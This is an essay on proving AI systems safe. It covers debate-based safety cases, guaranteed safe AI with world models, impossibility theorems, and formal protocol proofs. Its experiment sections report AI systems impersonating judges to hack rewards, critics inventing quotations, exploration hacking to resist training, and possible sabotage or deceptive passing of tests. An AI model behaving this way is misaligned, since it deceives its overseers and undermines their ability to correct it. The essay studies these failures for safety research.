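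The chatbot problems in the table are an attempt to get round this. Their designers started with questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and requests for medical advice. They produced variations of each sentence that kept its meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires a small network to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all those lists. A developer could use such a network to screen messages before they reach a larger AI system.

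The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The box may also include lists of numbers that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 refuted properties may have failed only at points that no user could reach. Even a perfect result would show only that the filter treats similar messages alike.

Harmful conduct is even harder to specify. Deleting files may be routine or disastrous, depending on whose files they are and whether copies exist, so a specification would have to cover those facts as well as the words of the instruction. Robustness cannot replace such a specification, because an AI system that complied with a dangerous request however the user phrased it would also be robust.

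## A safety case built on a theorem about debate between AI systems

Nobody can yet write a specification of harmful conduct, so AI developers argue for safety mostly from tests and expert judgement. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, outlined a safety case whose central evidence is instead a theorem about debate. In this training method, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. The judge's answers take the place of a written specification.

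### What current safety cases rest on

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute expected most of the crucial details in AI safety cases to depend on scientific debate about experiments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which its staff helped to write, follows that pattern. It starts from ways an AI system could cause harm, uses test tasks to stand in for them, and bases its argument on the system's results on those tasks.

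Developers' own reports also depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work, to show the kind of evidence it expected to need for more capable systems. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it believes that the system has no dangerous, coherent goals and is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, but nobody knows how to prove either claim.

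Experts can disagree about such arguments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and found that it mostly presented its evidence clearly. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported a separate claim, that AI systems up to the level of Opus 4.6 pose very little catastrophic risk by automating research.

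An alignment safety case is an argument that an AI system will not choose to cause serious harm even though it could. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the first detailed case of this kind, and the first to use theory about training as its central evidence. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it needs does not exist yet.

### How debate works and how it can fail

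Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. A person can check that quickly without understanding the program. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that the best way to win is to be right.

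The 2018 paper included a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power. If both play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes problems that might take longer than the age of the universe to solve directly.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can use an argument whose error neither side can locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 8,633, which equals 89 × 97, is prime, and supports this with three subclaims, that it has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. The honest debater can find the factor 89 and win by challenging the last subclaim. But if the number is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to find the factors. A quick test still shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the subclaims is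 false, but neither can tell which.

This is an obfuscated argument. The difficulty of factoring, which protects RSA encryption, here protects a liar.

### Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument. The other may challenge any step, and the judge examines only the challenged step. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the task requires, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

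People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper extends the result to judges whose answers vary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version, which has a Lipschitz premise like the one used to certify neural networks. A small change in the probabilities of the human answers must change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. When a debater challenges a step, the judge samples it 192*d*² log 100 times, where *d* is 150K rounded up. If K is 1 and the step is a question for a person, this requires about 20 million human judgements of one question. The number is constant, as the theorem guarantees, but far too large for anyone to use the protocol as written.

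Writing out a complete argument is also a heavy burden. For the program in the earlier example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. Their own protocol, prover–estimator debate, lets the debaters examine one branch of the argument instead:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely "yes" is.
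2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one of the subclaims as the question for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes his latest estimate.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the subclaim is simple enough for a human to judge.

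Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's new probabilities, or at the last step the human's answer, will show that his earlier estimate was too high or too low. Suppose she has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither of them can find it. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one, so he rejects her conclusion without finding the flaw. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% estimate that it is true is only slightly wrong and she gains very little.

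The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low without needing vastly more computation than she does.

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, a single mistake reverses the majority and ρ is 50. In a proof where every step must be correct, ρ is the number of steps. Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability is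 needed for usefulness but not for safety.

A further theorem concerns equilibrium, where neither debater can do noticeably better by changing strategy, given that Bob adapts to Alice. At equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy, a fairly modest level, requires an ε of 0.01 and premises that are almost perfectly true. If ρ is 4 and the debate has five rounds, the two debaters must come within 0.01 ÷ 4^6, or about 0.0000024, of their best possible rewards, on a scale where the final reward can be as large as 1. Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims, and her argument must be stable, on all but about one question in 410,000.

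The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs him by a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say "cannot be run", because every step requires the true answers. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, so with ten subclaims the factor is over a billion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected it. In Rushby's terms, this was logic doubt. The 2023 paper's main theorem about varying human answers is less subject to such doubt because it has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

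### The four claims of the debate safety case

The safety case of Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They wrote it with prover–estimator debate in mind, before that protocol's publication. It makes four claims:

| Claim | What a theorem could supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
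| Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as possible | Good debaters of a feasible size exist | Training has found them |
| Debaters who play this well are nearly always correct | Debate approximates a full examination of every argument | A full examination would find the truth |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | A limit on losses under continual retraining, if the rewards are right | The retraining is frequent enough and works |
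| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Nothing beyond a calculation from the error rate | Serious sabotage would take many bad actions |

As evidence for the claim about training, developers can observe that further training brings little improvement. This may only mean that the debaters are stuck. They might even be holding back deliberately, by never trying strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say they do not know how to rule it out. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that it is possible, by teaching AI systems to resist training on selected tasks.

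Nobody can test the claim about correctness by checking the answers directly, because debate is meant for questions that people cannot answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and have a simulated human judge decide each one. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that the process finds the truth. The process could reject a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, which may be right yet impossible to defend step by step. It could also accept a false argument that uses a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next, because a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice the change.

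The judge might also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but training would reward debaters for exploiting any systematic bias. For practical reasons, the judge is itself an AI system that imitates human judgement, so the developer has to show both that people judge well and that the AI imitates them faithfully. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

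The safety case relies on continued training to keep the error rate low in deployment. Debaters would argue over every action, and the developer would regularly retrain the system on the results. This works only if no single mistake is disastrous, because the correction comes after the mistake.

The last claim therefore depends on the setting. The researcher system works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It returns something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as though the system had planned them all. If it took 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand, about ten would be bad, so the claim would hold if sabotage needed a hundred. But experts would have to estimate that hundred by imagining how sabotage might work. The calculation fails if the system interferes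 with the reset or coordinates its errors across several sessions.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Still, it partly addresses the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases cover only the finished system, because it starts with the choice of training method and continues through deployment.

### A stronger theorem in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on prover–estimator debate for the same class of stable problems. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he uses the same calculation to choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

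Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when in fact a majority do not. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of picking a lie. Over five such rounds, the chance of following a lie to the human judge is at least (1/4)^5, or one in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times would catch her with 99% probability. If each claim rested on 99 papers, checking every paper at every round would require more than nine billion final questions.

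Bob's strategy is now an explicit calculation, so a developer could program it instead of relying on training to find it. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. This removes part of the doubt about whether training finds good play, although Alice still has to learn her strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can question but not look inside. In the five-round example, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 1,004 human answers. They argue that debate cannot extend to less stable problems unless researchers relax the black-box assumption, which all earlier debate theory shared. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answers to the judge.

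*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The theorems treat AI systems as better than people at computation, but their advantage may lie more in having learned facts that people have not. If a debate depends on how some untested material behaves, a human judge cannot settle it by thinking, however short the question is. Holland and colleagues add that a debater who wins honestly can still influence the judge on other matters by choosing which true statements to present.

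### Experiments with real debaters and judges

The experiments use much simpler debates than the theorems describe, so they test the premises only indirectly. In the experiment most relevant to the claim about training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained an AI system on mathematics problems, with a weaker system as the judge. Without a critic, the system learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy later fell while its rewards kept rising.

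Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a system trained on the correct answers. But in early trials with no length limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long criticism, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to impose a word limit, and they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

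The critic did not become honest either. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely invented quotations. The theorems assume that the judge answers the final question correctly, so these results do not contradict them. The results show that good play can include dishonesty when that assumption is false.

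Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of them and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's statements instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

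People may benefit from debate more than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI system did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

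The safety case needs an AI judge to respond to a debate as people do, and these results make that a risky assumption. The human judges were also still wrong 42% of the time after short debates about whole questions. People should do better on the small, concrete questions at the end of a recursive debate, but nobody has yet shown how much better when the debaters have trained to win.

### Recording doubts, and the risk of confirmation bias

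Buhl and colleagues write their case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which has a separate symbol for a defeater, a possible fact that would undermine the argument. They attach about a dozen defeaters to particular pieces of evidence, including shifting meanings of words and tampering with resets. Where they have no evidence, as for stability, they leave the evidence box empty, so a reader can see an unproved premise at the point where the argument uses it. In the BAN papers, the premise about honest participants was in the introduction, where few readers noticed it.

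Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, makes the search for defeaters central to writing a safety case. Developers look for doubts as they build the argument, and record why they rejected each one or what they changed in response. Somebody then has to decide whether the risk from the remaining doubts is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an honest AI system would pass a sabotage test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one that recognised the test would pass 90% of the time. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from the honest system, so it is very weak evidence of honesty.

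The method is partly a response to an old objection. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their view. She wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

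A list of defeaters gives limited protection against this, because its writers may miss the doubt that matters or dismiss it too easily. Reviewers with no stake in the result are more likely to press such doubts, as METR did when it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research. But outside review is not yet routine. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

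## Proposals for provably safe AI and the world model they require

The debate safety case asks a judge about each question rather than relying on a written specification of harm. Other researchers want to write such a specification and prove that an AI system's actions will satisfy it. For that they need a world model, which is a formal model of the AI system's environment used to predict the effects of its actions.

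### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that demanding mathematical proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling AI systems more intelligent than themselves. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful chips run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous equipment would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. This hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

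Verifiers still struggle with neural networks far smaller than a language model, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final deployed programs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which other AI systems would extract and rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. Nobody would have to trust these systems, because a simple program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one such checker that is only 300 lines long.

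They call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. However, the violation may occur only in some other structure that satisfies the axioms, not in the actual machine. The argument also doesn't help when the property has a proof but the axioms are false of the machine.

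A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for a family of such approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the co-authors. In this framework, a guaranteed safe AI system combines the AI with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The specification should reflect the risks society is willing to accept, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check what it does.

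Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
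| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive ones | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated search for failures; 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

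They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple's own version of the approach, Safeguarded AI, is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that has funded research on it.

### A tank with a hole in its world model

A much simpler system than an AI shows how the three components fit together. Suppose a water tank has a capacity of 100 litres and the specification is that it never overflows. Once a minute, a controller reads the level. If the tank contains 90 litres or less, the controller opens the inlet for that minute, which lets in at most 10 litres. Otherwise it keeps the inlet shut. People may draw water at any time.

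The proof that the tank never overflows is by induction, like Paulson's proofs about protocols. Every step preserves the property that the tank holds at most 100 litres:

1. The tank starts empty, so the property holds at the start.
2. If the level is 90 litres or less, one more minute can raise it to 100 at most. If it is above 90, the inlet is shut and the level cannot rise. Either way, the property still holds a minute later.
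3. A tank that holds at most 100 litres has not overflowed.

The property therefore holds forever. The proof covers every pattern of use, so it requires no predictions about use, and it is short enough to qualify for the top verifier grade.

Now suppose rain gets in through a gap in the lid at one litre a minute, and nobody draws any water. After eight minutes the tank holds 88 litres, so the controller opens the inlet again. After nine minutes it holds 99 litres, and the controller shuts the inlet. After ten minutes the rain has brought it to 100 litres, and in the eleventh minute the tank overflows.

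The controller has followed its rule exactly, and the theorem is still true, but it describes a tank that water can enter only through the inlet. Rechecking the proof or verifying the controller's code would not reveal the mistake, because the false premise is about the lid.

### Dickson's objections

Critics of provably safe AI think that the real world has many features that a formal model would miss. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, counts an article by Andrew Dickson as one of the two most substantial criticisms. Dickson argues that proofs work on systems of symbols with fully stated rules, such as computer programs, but that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a prover could use. A proof about an AI system in the world would therefore apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain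 representations" of it.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its landing software would not fail because of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor was defective.

Biology is much harder, because a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover its effects on a human body, which has trillions of cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered twenty minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Even a perfect set of rules would need accurate data about the body's starting state, which nobody can collect in enough detail.

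Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the system they are using. A mathematician can check a theorem without trusting its author. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can check the proof that came with it, but can't tell whether the proof is about the system that is answering them.

### Conservative models and backup systems

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions, and that a proof can set limits on a system without simulating it. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring can never swing further than its energy allows, and proving this doesn't require calculating the weight's position at any moment. This is a good answer to the claim that every proof needs a complete simulation, but it helps less with living things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would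 not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, the model might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting its value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. It also needs less data, because it has to include the true starting state among its possibilities but does not have to identify it.

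The tank can have a model like this. Suppose its designer assumes that up to two litres of rain can enter each minute, and adds a drain that removes at least two litres a minute. The controller now opens the inlet only if the tank holds 88 litres or less, and otherwise shuts it and opens the drain. One minute of filling can raise the level to at most 88 + 10 + 2 = 100 litres, and above 88 litres the drain keeps up with the rain. The new proof holds for any rainfall within the assumed limit, without a forecast.

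However, to allow for 50 litres of rain a minute, the designer would need a far bigger drain, and the controller could fill the tank only when it held 40 litres or less. No design would be safe under a model that allowed for any amount of rain. The two sides disagree largely about whether a world model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough for useful proofs. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that this is feasible for the systems that matter.

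Defenders of the framework also want a monitor that checks whether events stay within what the world model allows, and switches control to a simpler backup system if they don't. The guarantee is conditional on the world model, so it makes sense to keep testing the model, although the same reader objected that a guarantee would make a monitor pointless. The main difficulty is that the monitor may detect a problem too late. If rain started adding three litres a minute just as the controller opened the inlet at 88 litres, the tank would reach 101 litres before the next reading.

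The backup system can also make the proof easier. Engineers can check at each step that the complicated controller's next action will leave the simple controller able to take over safely, rather than verify everything the complicated controller might do. They need to look only a short way ahead, which partly answers Dickson's complaint that any guarantees would last only for short periods.

The more reliable the world model, the longer a guarantee lasts. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, and a system proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and each step is a minute, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.86% for a day but 59% for a year. Verifying the system again every morning does not improve the yearly figure unless somebody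 also checks the model against the world.

Dickson read the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework allows a specification to include probabilities of harm and requires only a limit on them. That is true of the 2024 paper, but Dickson was also criticising Tegmark and Omohundro, who had gone further and described systems for which violating a rule would be "provably physically impossible".

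### Designers and people

Omohundro also compared the proposals to bridge engineering, which has precise design rules and tables of material properties. Bridges that follow the rules rarely fall down, and an AI system could design a bridge and prove that the design followed them. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a flaw that the rules permit. Bridge design thus relies on a version of the honest-participant premise, which may not hold when the designer is an untrusted AI system.

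People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a range of things each person might do, and that the verifier could check the specification against all of them. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how this could work for human psychology. If the model allows every possible response to a chatbot's message, some responses will be disastrous and the verifier will have to reject every message. Excluding those responses requires evidence that the message won't provoke them, and nobody knows how to supply it.

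Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and they infer that if such a system is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for one plan, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers all plans and that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

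They are more convincing when they say that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. For example, someone reading a description of the tank might notice that it does not mention rain.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide what to prove. A controller that never lets in any water meets the tank's specification, but if the tank supplies a hospital, that would be worse than an overflow.

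Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code might have been valid throughout those years.

Broader properties are much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the circumstances, as it does when an AI system deletes files, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about which outcomes count as harm.

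A measurable substitute may work until an AI system starts to optimise for it. A chatbot that minimised complaints, for instance, might learn to discourage people from complaining. A system could instead learn the specification from people's choices, but several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. But a proof, unlike debate, needs the whole specification beforehand.

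It is sometimes easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than of its parts. For example, engineers can state how far a car must keep from anything in its path, even though nobody can state exactly which images show a pedestrian. A proof that the car keeps this distance has to connect its movements with what its cameras detect, so doubts about recognising pedestrians become doubts about the world model.

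Omohundro made a similar move when Dickson objected to the idea of proving DNA sequences harmless, suggesting that a synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a regulator's digital signature. Engineers might well prove that a machine obeys this rule, and the rule would be valuable because it would stop people from making whatever they liked. But the proof would not cover the regulator's judgement that a sequence is harmless.

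Such narrow guarantees have support outside the provable-safety movement. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties, meant to prevent specific dangerous actions by AI systems, ranked ninth in importance.

### What cheap proofs change

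Tegmark and Omohundro divided creating proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest. They predicted that AI would soon take over both, and wanted people to keep control of the specification.

The prediction has held up well. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) gave AI systems 423 specifications and asked for code and proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them, with up to 50 model calls for each. Yao concludes that the field now needs harder problems taken from modern software. AI systems are already writing proofs for some production code, as the work on cryptographic libraries showed.

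When proofs take little effort to produce, developers can prove a program again after every change, or redesign it until a proof succeeds. They can also require an AI system they don't trust to submit a proof with its work. An AI system could have written the tank's controller and its proof in moments, but the tank would still have overflowed.

AI can help with the remaining tasks too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, which would give people a concrete choice. An AI system could also list ways for water to get into a tank, but nobody could prove from the formal model that the list was complete, because completeness depends on the actual tank.

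*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, November 2026) argues that once a system has been proved safe, the risk moves to four places. The symbols in the title mark a difference between two kinds of claim. One proof is enough to show that a statement is provable, but showing that a program is safe requires ruling out every possible violation, as the proof about the tank did.

The first is the verifier, which may accept something that is not a proof. The kernel bugs in Lean were of this kind, and Kang and Kim report that one later version fixed three bugs that OpenAI had found by using AI to attack Lean. The second is the theory, the axioms behind the proof. If the axioms contradicted one another, they would prove every program safe, including unsafe ones. Mathematicians have studied the usual axioms for a century, so this risk should concern safety engineers least.

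The third place is the definitions, including the specification. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of the formal versions as unchecked. Lean can confirm that the formal statements follow from the axioms, but someone still has to read the definitions to find out whether the statements mean what mathematicians would expect.

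The last is the fit between the formal model and the deployed system, which has no counterpart in pure mathematics because its theorems are not deployed. In the water tank example, this fit failed when rain got in. Kang and Kim observe that many proofs can share a verifier, a theory and definitions, but the fit needs attention for every deployed system, where an adversary will be testing it. They are perhaps too hopeful about definitions, because a chatbot and a water tank need different specifications of harm, even if their programs can share a definition of whole numbers.

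### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several 2026 papers offered proofs that certain kinds of safety verification are impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, whether an AI assistant's program may run. There is no limit on how long the gatekeeper may take, but each approval requires evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

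The proof uses programs that work on a puzzle and do something forbidden only if they solve it. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that approved every safe program could therefore confirm, for every puzzle without a solution, that none exists. A result Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no procedure can do this. One program in the paper searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. To approve it, the gatekeeper would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

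Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because the gatekeeper can run one until it misbehaves. A time limit also makes it possible to decide whether any program is safe, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must do nearly as much work as running them to the limit. These results describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million short random programs and found that about 1.6% of those whose safety could be settled were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of these. This is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker would not choose a program at random.

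Kang and Kim prove that however good an AI system is at suggesting proofs or attacks, a search that stops after a set number of attempts will miss infinitely many that exist.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) makes the stronger claim that no fixed verifier can certify all the acceptable behaviour of an AI system once records of that behaviour become complex enough. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a random-looking record has high complexity.

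The theorem does not support this. Hasan proves that, beyond some limit, a verifier cannot establish both that a record is acceptable and that its complexity exceeds a given number. But mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the claim about complexity is unprovable by itself, so the theorem leaves open whether the verifier can establish that the record is acceptable. Often it can, as when a simple program confirms that none of a million irregular water levels is above 100 litres. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but checking those proofs would also require a fixed set of rules, so they would run into the same limit if the broader conclusion were correct.

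Neither paper rules out proving that a particular program is safe. The tank's controller has such a proof. When people cited Turing's result against the original proposal, Omohundro replied that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software with a proof in mind. Pérez-Acle agrees that a gatekeeper can do its job without judging every program correctly. It needs a checkable class that includes every program it must run and no forbidden ones. The Linux operating system does something similar with eBPF programs, which extend its core. It runs only those that its verifier can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones.

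Rejecting a safe program is a small loss if the programmer can rewrite it in a form that passes, but a large one if the class excludes every AI system capable enough to be useful. The theorems do not show whether it does. One alternative is to leave the AI system itself unverified and verify the software through which it acts. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that this software will carry out only what a stated policy allows, whatever the AI system requests, provided that all the system's effects on the outside world pass through it.

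## What the cases share, and what would take the place of perfect cryptography

Eight of the cases so far involve a proof and a fault that a reader might have expected the proof to rule out. There is no such fault to report for the debate safety case or the proposals for provably safe AI, because nobody has deployed an AI system that relies on either. For these two, the table lists the premises most at risk.

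| Case | What the proof established | What it assumed or left out | Who found the gap, and how | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol | Alice and Bob reach the right beliefs about keys and nonces | Assumed that everyone with an account follows the rules | Lowe, with an attack that the model checker FDR can also find | Bob's name in his reply |
| Otway–Rees protocol | Both users come to believe in the new key | Assumed that the server checks who is asking | Boyd and Mao, by hand | The server also checks the unencrypted names |
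| Simplified Otway–Rees | The same beliefs, with one nonce unencrypted | Assumed that the server's reply shows whom the key is for | Boyd and Mao, by hand; Paulson, when a proof would not go through | Both names in the server's reply |
| Recursive authentication protocol | Session keys stay secret | Assumed perfect cryptography, which a reused pad does not provide | Ryan and Schneider, from the algebra of exclusive-or | A different pad for each key |
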